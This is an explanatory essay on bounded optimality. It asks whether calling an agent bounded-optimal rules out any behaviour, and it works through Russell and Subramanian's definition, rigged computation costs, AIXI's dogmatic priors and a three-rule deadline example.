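# Does calling an agent bounded-optimal say anything about its behaviour?

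## What it means to call an agent bounded-optimal

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents that have limited time and computing power. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts: a chess program, a mail sorter, an animal, a shopper. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program its machine could run, on average over a stated set of environments. The idea comes from artificial intelligence. Psychologists, economists and philosophers use similar ideas, often to explain why capable people reason in ways that are mistakes according to textbook theories of rational choice.

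Bounded optimality grew out of bounded rationality, a term that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, Simon wanted economists to replace the perfectly informed and calculating "economic man" with a kind of rationality that real organisms could achieve. His own models were mostly of satisficing, which means searching until something good enough turns up. Bounded optimality also takes an agent's limits into account, but requires the best performance possible within them. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz used the phrase in 1987, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gave it an exact definition. Whether the label tells anyone what an agent will do depends on the details of that definition, particularly on who specifies the parts it leaves open.

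### The definition, step by step

Russell and Subramanian first describe an agent only by its inputs and outputs, leaving out beliefs, plans and reasoning. At each tick of a clock, the agent receives a percept (whatever its sensors deliver at that moment) and produces an action. The *agent function*, f, maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. This function is the agent's behaviour, including what the agent would do after percepts that never arrive. Doing nothing counts as an action, so the function is defined even while the agent is still thinking, and slowness is part of its behaviour.

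An *environment*, E, is a set of states with a starting state and two rules. One rule gives the next state, from the current state and the agent's action. The other gives the percept that each state sends to the agent, which may reveal only part of what is going on. An agent function placed in an environment generates one history of states, written effects(f, E). (The environments here are deterministic, to keep the notation short; the results do not hang on it.)

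The *machine*, M, is the fixed device that runs the agent's program, which Russell and Subramanian call the "architecture". L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. In each tick, M executes a finite number of instructions, updates the program's internal state and outputs an action, which may be the null action. A program l running on M therefore produces a definite agent function, Agent(l, M). The same program will often produce a different agent function on a faster machine, because its answers arrive sooner.

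An agent function is *feasible* on M if some program in L_M produces it:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is a stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but feasible only if some program on the given machine gives it at the right time step. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but in Russell and Subramanian's illustration it might take 10^50 times too long.

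Memory also restricts the set. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, so the machine can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. Suppose an agent has only two possible percepts and two possible actions. Over 26 ticks it could meet 2 + 4 + … + 2^26 = 2^27 − 2 different percept sequences, and an agent function has to specify one of the two actions for each. That makes 2^(2^27 − 2) agent functions, vastly more than there are programs, so the machine can implement only a tiny fraction of them, even for an agent this simple.

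The *utility function*, U, measures success by assigning a number to each history of states according to a stated standard. Because U depends on the whole history and not only the final state, it can account for deadlines by assigning a lower number when the right action comes too late. U is external to the agent, which need not represent it. Russell and Subramanian write that U "defines the problem to be solved by the designer".

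The value of a program on a machine in one environment is the utility of the history that results:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

Usually the designer has in mind a whole *environment class*, **E**, with a probability p(E) for each member. The value of the program is then the average, weighted by those probabilities:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summed over every E in **E**

A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program in L_M has a higher value:

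l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

"Argmax" means the item for which the quantity is largest. If several programs tie, each is bounded-optimal, even if they behave differently. For example, two agents have exactly the same value if they differ only in how they would respond to percepts that no environment in the class ever delivers.

A perfectly rational agent has the function f_opt that scores best among all agent functions, including those the machine cannot implement. In tournament chess against grandmasters, it would have to find the best move every time before its clock ran out, and Russell and Subramanian hold that no program on a standard personal computer can do this. A bounded-optimal chess player is a program with the best expected score under tournament conditions among those that fit in the computer's memory. Because there are finitely many such programs, at least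 one must be bounded-optimal, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which.

Bounded optimality ranks programs rather than single actions or trains of thought because a program covers all of an agent's decisions, including how long to think, and is what a designer actually writes. An earlier proposal, which the statistician I. J. Good named "type II" rationality, was to pick the best deliberation for each decision, taking into account the time that deliberation takes. But picking the best deliberation is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original decision.

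### Four slots, and who fills them

By definition, a program is bounded-optimal only relative to a machine, an environment class and a utility function, and it may no longer be bounded-optimal if any of the three changes. The best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer is probably not the best one for a machine a thousand times faster. It also may not be the best against beginners, or under a scoring rule that gives nothing for a draw.

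| Slot | In the chess example | For a designer | For an observer of a finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, M (with L_M) | A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory | Fixed at the start | Partly known at best |
| Environments, **E**, with probabilities | Tournament games against a population of grandmasters | Fixed at the start | Only the cases that happened to come up |
| Utility, U | Points scored | Fixed at the start | A guess |
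| Program, l | The best scorer | The thing to find | Hidden; only its actions show |

Russell and Subramanian's designer fixes three things before calling any program optimal: first the environments and the utility function, then the class of machines. The designer then proposes a way of constructing programs and proves that it yields bounded-optimal ones.

An observer works backwards from a limited stretch of behaviour, some actions that followed some percepts. This is less than the agent function and much less than the program, so the observer has to conjecture the rest. *Resource Rationality*, by the philosopher Thomas Icard (2023), lists what the conjecture has to include: a goal, a space of programs that the agent could be running and, in many models, a separate penalty for the computation that each program uses. Even the goal can be specified in many ways. Icard notes that utility may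 stand for a score set by an experimenter, evolutionary fitness, pleasure, preferences inferred from choices, or what is objectively good, and that in many of these cases it reflects the theorist's idea of things going well, not the agent's.

Calling an agent bounded-optimal can mean two different things. A designer means that the program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine, set of environments and utility function. An observer who doesn't specify these may be claiming only that some machine, environments and utility function exist for which the behaviour would be bounded-optimal, which is a much weaker claim.

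### What a claim rules out

To say how much weaker, we need a way to tell how informative a claim is. The usual one goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who saw scientific theories as fundamentally prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which can be restated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". The *empirical content* of a claim is the set of possible observations that it rules out. One claim has more content than another if it rules out everything the other does and more. If neither set contains the other, we can't say which claim has more content without a further measure. A claim that rules out no possible observation is *vacuous*. It may be true ("it will rain tomorrow or it will not"), but nobody can use it to predict anything.

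The economists Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya formalise this idea in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014). They define the empirical content of a theory as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it, and show that this consists of axioms that each rule out a certain combination of facts. Anything else in the original theory, such as claims about hidden preferences, drops out unless it helps to exclude some pattern in the data.

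A claim of bounded optimality easily passes this test once it specifies the machine, the environment and the scoring. The claim that a certain chess program is bounded-optimal for the 8-megabyte computer, the grandmasters and the usual scoring is false if another program fits the same computer and has a higher average score, though one lost game proves little. Some of what the claim rules out follows from the machine alone, since that computer will not play perfect chess whatever program it runs. The word "optimal" adds information only by excluding behaviour that the machine could have produced and that would have done worse.

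### A target, an assumption, a description

People call agents bounded-optimal for at least three purposes, and vacuity is not equally worrying in all of them.

In engineering, bounded optimality is a design target. Russell and Subramanian propose it as the proper goal for artificial intelligence because, they argue, a proof that an agent is bounded-optimal translates directly into desirable actual behaviour. The designer chooses a machine, an environment class and a utility function in advance, so calling the agent bounded-optimal is a substantive claim even if the agent falls short. The utility function may still omit something important, or the best program may be too hard to find. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve once the space of programs grows, so they also offer a looser goal. A program meets it if it would match every rival on sufficiently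 complex problems if it ran on a machine faster by some constant factor.

Researchers who study the mind use optimality differently, as a *working assumption*. They suppose that people make the best use of limited mental resources, work out what that would look like, and compare it with what people do. This method is now widely known as resource-rational analysis. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that the mismatches are the valuable part, since each one may point to a mental limit that the model has left out. If a "constraint" is any psychological factor that lowers performance, then every agent is doing its best relative to its constraints. In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) accepts that this makes the assumption unfalsifiable, but treats that as an advantage because only claims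 about which constraints the agent has can then be wrong. This seems fair as long as nobody reports the assumption as a finding about the agent.

The remaining use is to describe an existing agent, such as a person, an animal or a piece of software. The speaker may only be saying how good the agent's design is, or may be starting to explain its behaviour, by claiming that the agent behaves as it does *because* that behaviour is the best available to it. Icard points out that such an explanation can work only if the problem the theorist writes down resembles something in the agent's evolution, development or learning that could have pushed it towards the optimum. In both cases the speaker means to tell us something about the agent, so the description fails if it rules nothing out.

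An observer may be able to call any behaviour bounded-optimal by choosing the machine, the environments and the utility function afterwards to fit it. Icard uses the example of a shopper who takes the first acceptable box of crackers and walks on. An observer calls this bounded-optimal because reading labels takes time, the brands hardly differ, and the shopper has better things to do. If the shopper instead reads every label in the aisle, that is bounded-optimal too, for a fast reader on a strict diet. If the shopper takes a box, puts it back, wanders off and returns for the same box, the observer can explain that by a poor memory and a shop where better crackers may appear at any moment. "For any behavior whatsoever", Icard writes, "there will be some analysis on which it is optimal." If that holds without restriction, which needs proof, then calling the shopper bounded-optimal rules out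 nothing that the shopper might have done.

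## Check what is ruled out when the machine or the environments are left open

An observer who may choose the machine, the environments and the utility function all at once can, unsurprisingly, find a combination that makes any behaviour bounded-optimal. It is more useful to know how little freedom is enough. We can find this out by giving the observer one freedom at a time, starting with the machine.

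### A machine with one program

Suppose the environments and the utility function are fixed and only the machine is left open. Let l be the program the agent is running, and let S be a machine that can run only l, so that L_S = { l }. Then l is bounded-optimal on S, whatever the environments and the utility function are, because S can run no better program. A music box with one tune pinned to its cylinder is a machine of this kind, and it plays as well as it can even if it plays badly.

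The argument applies to any behaviour that some machine can produce in time, which includes any behaviour an observer could see in a finite record. If the record lasts T ticks and there are finitely many possible percepts, the agent could have met only finitely many percept sequences, and a machine can store an action for each one in a table and look it up. Over an unlimited run, there are agent functions that no computer can produce, but no one could tell from a finite record that an agent has one of them. So the claim "there is a machine on which this agent is bounded-optimal" rules out no possible observation. It is vacuous however carefully the environments and the utility function are chosen.

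### Rigged prices

A critic can reasonably reject the example of a one-program machine, because a real agent could usually have done something else. But the observer can get the same result on a machine that runs a wide range of programs by penalizing computation.

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model a decision-maker as choosing among Turing machines, abstract computers that each stand for one program. A complexity function assigns each program a complexity on each input, which may reflect running time, memory, the number of internal states, or how hard the program is to think of. The agent's utility depends on both the payoff and this complexity. They remark that one can easily find a complexity function that leads agents to choose a particular automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states), "simply by charging appropriately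 for the number of states".

If the observer may set a price for each program separately, the recipe is completely general. Let V(l) be a program's average score before costs and c(l) its price, and let l* be the program the observer wants to defend. Set c(l*) = 0, and charge every rival more than the amount by which it outscores l*:

c(l) > V(l) − V(l*)

Rearranging gives V(l) − c(l) < V(l*), so l* has the best score after costs.

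In a game from Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), the optimal behaviour depends on how much computation costs. A player sees a random odd number of a given length and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Guessing is better than declining only if the guess is right more than 99.9% of the time, so the real choice is between working out the answer and declining. Working it out earns a dollar more, so it is optimal if the computation costs less than a dollar, and declining is optimal if it costs more. Halpern and Pass use the game to explain why most people would give up on long numbers. But an observer who can set the cost separately for each number can also explain a player who declines to say whether 9 is prime and then spends a week working out the answer for a 400-digit number.

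Halpern and Pass write that their basic framework restricts behaviour only by requiring that strategies be computable, and that further restrictions come from specific costs, such as a cost for using memory. They also show that a program that falls short of the best by ε becomes the best if switching to any other program costs slightly more than ε. They have sensible cases in mind, such as a recommended program that anyone can download from a web page while every alternative takes work to implement. But the argument doesn't require ε to be small, so a large enough switching cost makes even the worst program on the machine the best.

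One way to restrain the observer is to allow only a single exchange rate between resources and utility, so that a second of computing or a unit of energy costs the same in every program. Icard argues that this severely limits how far anyone can invent costs to fit the behaviour. It does, provided the observer has to measure the resource and can't define it to suit. One popular cost shows what happens otherwise. In this model the agent starts from a default, δ, which gives each action a probability, and pays for moving away from it. The price is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With EU(a) for the expected utility of action a and β for the exchange rate, Icard shows that the best probabilities are

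π(a) ∝ δ(a) · e^(β·EU(a))

where "∝" means "proportional to". The formula also runs backwards. Given any observed probabilities π, choose the default

δ(a) ∝ π(a) · e^(−β·EU(a))

and π comes out optimal. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, β is 1, and the agent picks the worthless action 90% of the time. A default that picks it about 96% of the time makes this the best the agent can do. The exchange rate was the same throughout, but the observer was free to choose the agent's habits.

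The choice of complexity function can weaken a claim of bounded optimality as much as the choice of machine can, unless evidence other than the behaviour in question supports the function chosen. Halpern and colleagues think experiments could presumably test this choice.

### Environments built around the agent

Now suppose the machine M is fixed, with no special resource requirements, and the observer chooses the environments. Let f be any deterministic agent function that M can produce. The run lasts T ticks, there are finitely many percepts, and any sequence of them may arrive. The utility function takes at least two values, a better one, g, and a worse one, b, and an environment can produce either regardless of the percepts it has delivered.

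The construction has one environment for each possible sequence of T percepts, and each environment has a positive probability. An environment delivers its percepts in order, regardless of what the agent does, and at each tick compares the agent's action with the one f prescribes. If every action matches, the history has utility g. At the first mismatch, the environment switches permanently to the worse outcome, and the history has utility b.

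A program that produces f gets g in each of these environments, and no program can average more than g. A program with any other agent function departs from f after some percept sequence. At least one of the environments produces that sequence, and the program gets b there, so its average is below g. The program that produces f is therefore bounded-optimal, and any program that ties with it behaves the same way for all T ticks.

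With two percepts, two actions and two ticks, there are four environments. An agent function specifies an action for each of six percept sequences (two of length one and four of length two), so there are 2^6 = 64 agent functions. Let g be 1, b be 0 and the four environments be equally likely. The favoured function scores 1. A function that differs from it on only one sequence scores 3/4 if that sequence has length two and 1/2 if it has length one.

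Making f the only optimal behaviour requires both a utility function with two values and an environment for every percept sequence. If the class contains only one of these environments, f is still optimal, but it ties with every function that agrees with it on that percept sequence. If the utility function has only one value, f is still optimal, but it ties with every other function. The finite horizon mainly keeps the list of environments finite.

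On the 8-megabyte chess computer, a program that resigns on its first move is bounded-optimal for a tournament in which the arbiter awards the point to a player who resigns at once and scores every other game as a loss.

If the environments are left open, calling a behaviour bounded-optimal on a machine M rules out only the behaviours M can't produce. That may still be a great deal, since the 8-megabyte computer can implement only a tiny fraction of all agent functions. But the word "optimal" rules out nothing more, because "this behaviour is bounded-optimal on M for some environments" excludes exactly as much as "M can produce this behaviour".

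An observer who may choose only the probabilities, while the set of environments stays fixed, has much less freedom to call a program bounded-optimal. If one program scores lower than another in every environment in the set, its average is lower too, however the environments are weighted. For example, if a chess program does worse than one particular rival against every opponent on a fixed list, it isn't optimal under any weighting of those opponents. *Choosing how to choose* proves a converse result for ways of making choices, using a version of Wald's complete class theorem from statistics. If a way of choosing doesn't maximise expected utility under any assignment of probabilities, some alternative has a higher expected score in every state of the world.

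*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, which discusses pathological behaviour as sound inference from a bad starting belief, takes this theorem to suggest that for any behaviour, some prior belief makes it "Bayes Optimal". This is right if the patient may believe in any environment, including one that punishes every alternative, but not if the possible situations and their payoffs are fixed. Suppose one bet pays $3 if it rains, another pays $3 if it stays dry, and a third option pays $1 either way. Whatever the chance of rain, at least one of the bets is worth $1.50 or more on average, so no belief about the weather makes taking the dollar the best choice.

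### Including every environment

Another way to restrain the observer is to forbid leaving any environment out. *AIXI*, an idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, works like this. It has unlimited computing power and starts from a universal prior, which gives some positive probability to every computable environment. It then acts so as to maximise its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted. A standard way to set the probabilities is to favour environments with short descriptions. How short a description is depends on the language, which the theory specifies by choosing a universal Turing machine, a computer that can imitate any other. (This computer only sets the odds. It does not run the agent.)

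For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy (their word for an agent function), they construct a universal prior, which they call a *dogmatic prior*, that makes AIXI follow that policy almost all the time.

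Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior and add one environment. It behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows a chosen policy, but after the first departure it gives zero reward forever, which they call "hell". They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and scale the ordinary prior down to a weight of ε/2. Both predict the same percepts while the agent follows the policy, so no evidence changes their relative weights, and AIXI keeps assigning the hell environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

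Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore conforms whenever its expected reward from conforming is more than ε. With ε at 0.01, AIXI assigns about 99% probability to departing leading to hell, so it conforms and never tests the threat as long as its expected reward from conforming is above 0.01.

The policy can be poor. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average reward of 1/3. Under a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI follows it and earns less than a random guesser. Leike and Hutter also apply the result to a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. Under some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

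AIXI may deviate from the policy only when the policy's expected future reward falls to ε or below. If the agent has a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter can set ε low enough that this never happens, so each policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. This is the same punishing construction as before, but it excludes no environment. Including every environment does not give the claim any content, because the observer can still choose how to weight them.

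The result carries over to limited machines. If an agent function is the best of all agent functions and a machine can implement it, it is the best of those the machine can implement.

Leike and Hutter also examine a standard that needs no weights. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. We can then build a "buddy environment" that replays that history and gives full reward for ever if the agent takes the given policy's next action, and zero for ever if it doesn't. The given policy beats its rival there. The environment needs to store only one history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy is not.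 Pareto optimality ruled out the bad chess program because one rival beat it in every environment considered, but it rules out no policy once the set includes every computable environment.

Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these constructions unnatural, but a language needs little rigging to favour a simple policy. One way to measure the bias is to count the extra bits needed to run programs written for one universal machine on the other. Running the rigged machine's programs on the ordinary one takes roughly the bits needed to describe the policy and ε, plus a fixed overhead. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one takes at most 10 extra bits if ε is 1/1,000. A limit on these extra bits would rule out dogmatic priors for very complicated policies but probably allow one for "always do nothing". Leike and Hutter point out that such a limit only moves the problem,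 because someone still has to choose the ordinary machine.

There are exceptions. The threat of later punishment does not affect an agent that cares only about the next reward, and AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction. Dogmatic priors depend on punishments that never end, so they also lose their effect on an agent that looks far enough ahead in an ergodic Markov decision process, a type of environment where the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

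Leike extended the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Every environment in the class gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent obeys the policy and sends it to hell otherwise, and the prior shifts most of each environment's weight to its twin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents dogmatic priors as a real problem for AIXI and recommends adding exploration. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that one were real. This advice is good for a designer who wants an agent that learns, but it doesn't make "optimal for some prior" more informative to an observer, because the dogmatic agent is still optimal for its prior.

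### Ties

Once the machine, the environments with their probabilities, and the utility function are fixed, the bounded-optimal programs are those with the highest expected utility. Calling an agent bounded-optimal then rules out every feasible behaviour except those these programs produce. How much that excludes depends on how many programs tie for the highest expected utility.

A tie in score is harmless when the programs differ only in how they would respond to percepts that never arrive, because nobody watching the agent could tell them apart.

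Ties that an observer can see are more serious, and a constant utility function is the simplest way to produce them. If every history is worth the same, every program is bounded-optimal on every machine. So an observer who may choose only the utility function can call anything the machine can do bounded-optimal. Banning constant functions does not prevent this, because a utility function can also reward one exact history and nothing else.

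All programs can also tie without the designer intending it. Suppose a designer scores programs on a computer by whether they find a certain proof, but the shortest proof is too long to fit in the computer's memory. The utility function has two values, but no program on this machine can reach the higher one. Every program scores zero, including one that does nothing, so every program is bounded-optimal.

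Leike and Hutter give a case in which the tie comes from the environments. Under their *indifference prior*, which is a universal prior, all policies are equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. In a version with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, their rigged universal machine reads a string of m bits and flips the agent's action wherever the string has a 1. All strings are equally likely, so the resulting actions are random whatever the agent does, and its choices don't affect what it should expect. The prior is fully specified and includes every computable environment, yet calling an agent optimal under it rules out no behaviour.

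In some games, no pair of programs is optimal for both players at once. Halpern and Pass describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player loses 1 from their payoff for using a deterministic program and 2 for using a randomising one. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, a fixed move does just as well as randomising before the deduction, and better after it. But if either player settles on a fixed move, the other can pick the move that beats it.

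### Agents that toss coins

The environments that punish departures from f are built for a deterministic f. If an agent goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, neither action is a departure. The environments can still punish actions the agent never takes. That makes the agent optimal, but it ties with every agent that sticks to the same permitted actions, including one that always goes left.

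When agents have unlimited memory and computation carries no penalty, a randomising agent can at best tie with the best deterministic one. It could toss all its coins at the start and then follow whichever deterministic program they select, with the same expected score. That score is an average of the programs' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If a randomising agent is optimal, then some deterministic agent is optimal too.

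Limited memory changes this. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a well-known example in which a driver is going home at night on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember having passed one already.

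A deterministic driver either always exits, and gets 0, or never exits, and gets 1. Tossing a coin in advance to choose between these plans can't average more than 1. But a driver who randomises afresh at each junction, exiting with probability q, has an expected payoff of

4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 2q − 3q²

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. On a machine with no memory and a source of random numbers, a program that exits a third of the time does strictly better than any deterministic program.

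The best probability of exiting depends on the payoffs. If the first exit is worth 2q − 1, the second exit 1 and the motel 0, then the unique best probability is q, for any q between 0 and 1. An observer who is free to choose the payoffs can therefore call any exact frequency of exiting optimal, but only if they also assume that the driver is forgetful.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if an agent can always tell an earlier point on its path from a later one, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as any randomised one. If this kind of forgetfulness prevents it from telling them apart, randomising is strictly better for some payoffs. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) finds a related difference in games with finite memory, where choosing a deterministic strategy at random in advance allows strictly fewer patterns of behaviour than randomising at each step.

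Icard gives a less artificial example. An agent watches a series of coin flips and has to say which of two equally likely coins is producing them. One coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. The agent's memory has only two states. The best deterministic program guesses the 99% coin until the first tails and the other coin from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but after 500 it does no better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost always produced a tails. A program that returns to its original guess with a probability of about 3% each time it sees heads is right about 77% of the time, however long the series becomes.

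Piccione and Rubinstein also found that the driver's best advance plan can look wrong at the junction, even though the driver has learned nothing unexpected. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency, because the considerations at the two stages differ. The dispute doesn't affect bounded optimality, which ranks whole programs by their expected score from the start.

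### What "almost any behaviour" means

Any behaviour that an observer could record in a finite time is bounded-optimal on some machine, whatever the environments and the utility function. If the machine is fixed but the environments are left open, any behaviour the machine can produce is bounded-optimal for some environments, so only behaviours it cannot produce are ruled out. This includes randomised behaviour if the machine has a source of randomness, but without a memory limit or a penalty for computation, randomised behaviour is never the only optimum.

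Each behaviour usually needs its own specification, and a specification that makes one behaviour optimal may rule out all the others. In the example with two ticks, the environments that make one of the 64 agent functions optimal rule out the other 63.

| What the observer may choose | What can count as bounded-optimal | What the claim still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Any behaviour over a finite time | Nothing |
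| The price of each program | Anything the machine can do | Only what the machine cannot do |
| The environments and their probabilities | Anything the machine can do | Only what the machine cannot do |
| The utility function | Anything the machine can do | Only what the machine cannot do |
| Only the probabilities of a fixed set of environments | Programs that are best under some weighting | Also any program that a single rival beats in every environment |
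| Nothing | The highest-scoring programs, including ties | Also every program with a lower score |

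## Count what is ruled out: three decision rules and a deadline

An observer often has partial knowledge of an agent's environments, such as roughly how long the agent had to think. How much a claim of bounded optimality then rules out depends on the details. Russell and Subramanian give an example small enough to check every case.

Their machine has to answer before a deadline, like an automated mail sorter that must read the zip code on one letter before the next arrives. It runs decision rules. Each rule takes a fixed time to produce an answer and has a quality, which is the expected reward for acting on that answer. (For the mail sorter, the right bin is worth 1 and the wrong bin 0, so a rule's quality is its accuracy.) There are three rules:

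| Rule | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| r2 | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| r3 | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

A program is a list of rules, without repeats, that the machine runs in order. When a signal marks the deadline, the machine acts on the answer from the best rule it has finished, and scores 0 if it has finished none. If it finishes its list before the deadline, it acts then, but gains nothing by being early.

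This makes 15 programs: three with one rule, six with two and six with three. The formula that Russell and Subramanian print for the number of lists gives 9 because it leaves out the choice of which rules to include. The machine can run all 15, so the claim can rule out a program here only because it isn't optimal. Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of r1r2r3, the program that runs the three rules in that order, and name r1r2 as optimal for one kind of deadline. The other values and all the counts below follow from their definitions but do not appear in their paper.

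### Performance profiles

A program's *performance profile*, Q(t), is the quality of the answer the machine would give if the deadline came at time t. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, drew such curves for procedures a robot could use to classify objects on a conveyor belt. They also coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can stop at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs.

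A single rule has a profile with one step. The profile of r2, for example, is 0 until 5 seconds and 0.5 from then on. The profile of r1r2r3 rises in three steps, to 0.2 at 2 seconds, 0.5 at 7 seconds and 0.7 at 14 seconds. No profile falls, because the machine keeps its best answer.

A program's value is its average quality at the deadline, V = Σ p(t) · Q(t), where p(t) is the probability that the deadline comes at time t and Q(t) is the program's quality at that time. For continuous time, the sum becomes an integral and p a density. If all deadlines up to time T are equally likely, the value is the area under the profile up to T, divided by T. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train language models on the same kind of objective. They draw a limit on the length of the model's reasoning from a chosen distribution and reward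 the answer the model gives at that limit.

Some comparisons don't depend on the probabilities, as with the chess program that a rival outperformed against every opponent. Russell and Subramanian say that one profile *dominates* another if it is never lower. If the dominating profile is also strictly higher over some period when deadlines sometimes fall, the program with the lower profile cannot be optimal.

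### A uniform deadline

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The 15 programs have only five different profiles over that time.

| Programs | Quality over the first 10 seconds | Area | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2, r2r1, r2r3, r2r1r3, r2r3r1 | 0.5 from 5 s | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.25 |
| r1r2, r1r2r3 | 0.2 from 2 s, 0.5 from 7 s | 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 0.25 |
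| r3, r3r1, r3r2, r3r1r2, r3r2r1 | 0.7 from 7 s | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.21 |
| r1r3, r1r3r2 | 0.2 from 2 s, 0.7 from 9 s | 0.2 × 7 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.1 | 0.21 |
| r1 | 0.2 from 2 s | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.16 |

Seven programs tie at 0.25, so calling the agent bounded-optimal rules out the other eight. That is fairly weak for a claim that specifies everything, and it happens because every rule coincidentally gains 0.1 of quality per second of run time. Running r1 before r2 therefore gains 0.2 for the five seconds r2 takes and loses 0.5 for the two seconds r2 is delayed, and these cancel exactly. If r1's quality were 0.21, only r1r2 and r1r2r3 would be optimal, and the claim would rule out 13 programs. At 0.19, only the five programs that start with r2 would be optimal. An observer who measured r1's quality to the nearest tenth could not tell which of these cases applies.

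Russell and Subramanian prove several lemmas that narrow the search for an optimal list. Some optimal list has its rules in increasing order of quality, because deleting a worse rule that follows a better one never lowers the profile. Adding a better rule at the end never lowers the value, so some optimal list ends with the best rule. For three rules, this leaves four lists to check: r3, r1r3, r2r3 and r1r2r3. For more rules, they use dynamic programming to build the best list from the best shorter lists.

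These lemmas help a designer, who needs only one optimal program. An observer can't use them to conclude that an agent isn't optimal, because they don't imply that every optimal program is in order. The program r2r1 is optimal for this deadline even though it is out of order and lacks the best rule.

### Leaving the timing open

Suppose the observer knows only that deadlines can fall anywhere in the first 10 seconds and never later. The density may have any shape as long as it is positive throughout that interval. This rules out one program, the one that runs r1 alone, because the profile of r1r2 is the same until 7 seconds and higher afterwards, and some deadlines fall after 7 seconds.

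Each of the other 14 programs is optimal for some density. If nearly all deadlines fall between 5 and 7 seconds, the five programs that start with r2 are best, because no other program has an answer better than 0.2 by then. If nearly all fall between 7 and 9 seconds, the five that start with r3 are best. The programs r1r3 and r1r3r2 are best if half the deadlines fall between 2 and 5 seconds and nearly all the rest after 9. The programs r1r2 and r1r2r3 are best if 96% of the deadlines fall between 2 and 5 seconds and 1% fall in each of the other four intervals (0–2, 5–7, 7–9 and 9–10). They score 0.204 in that case, just ahead of r1r3 at 0.203.

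The observer can rule out more if deadlines sometimes come later. If the density must be positive throughout the first 20 seconds, five programs can never be optimal:

| Program | A program that dominates it | When the rival is better |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | r1r2 | After 7 s |
| r2 | r2r3 | After 12 s |
| r2r1 | r2r3 | After 12 s |
| r1r2 | r1r2r3 | After 14 s |
| r2r1r3 | r2r3 | From 12 to 14 s |

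The first four never run r3, although there is sometimes time for it. The fifth wastes two seconds on r1 when it already has a better answer. Each of the other ten programs is optimal for some density, such as the one given above for that program with 1% of the deadlines spread evenly between 10 and 20 seconds instead.

An observer who knows the shape of the distribution can do much better, even without knowing its scale. Russell and Subramanian also consider exponential deadlines, where the chance that the deadline comes in the next second stays the same however long the machine has waited. If m is the mean, the probability that the deadline comes after time t is e^(−t/m). The value of r1r3, for example, is

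0.2 · e^(−2/m) + 0.5 · e^(−9/m)

The first term is the step up to 0.2 at 2 seconds, and the second is the further step of 0.5 at 9 seconds. With a mean of 10 seconds, r1r3 and r1r3r2 score 0.367 and every other program scores less, so the claim rules out 13 programs. If the observer may choose any mean, the claim still rules out 12. The programs r1r3 and r1r3r2 are optimal when the mean is above about 6.6 seconds, r1r2r3 is optimal when the mean is below that, and no other program is ever optimal.

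### Deadlines that are too short, and smaller machines

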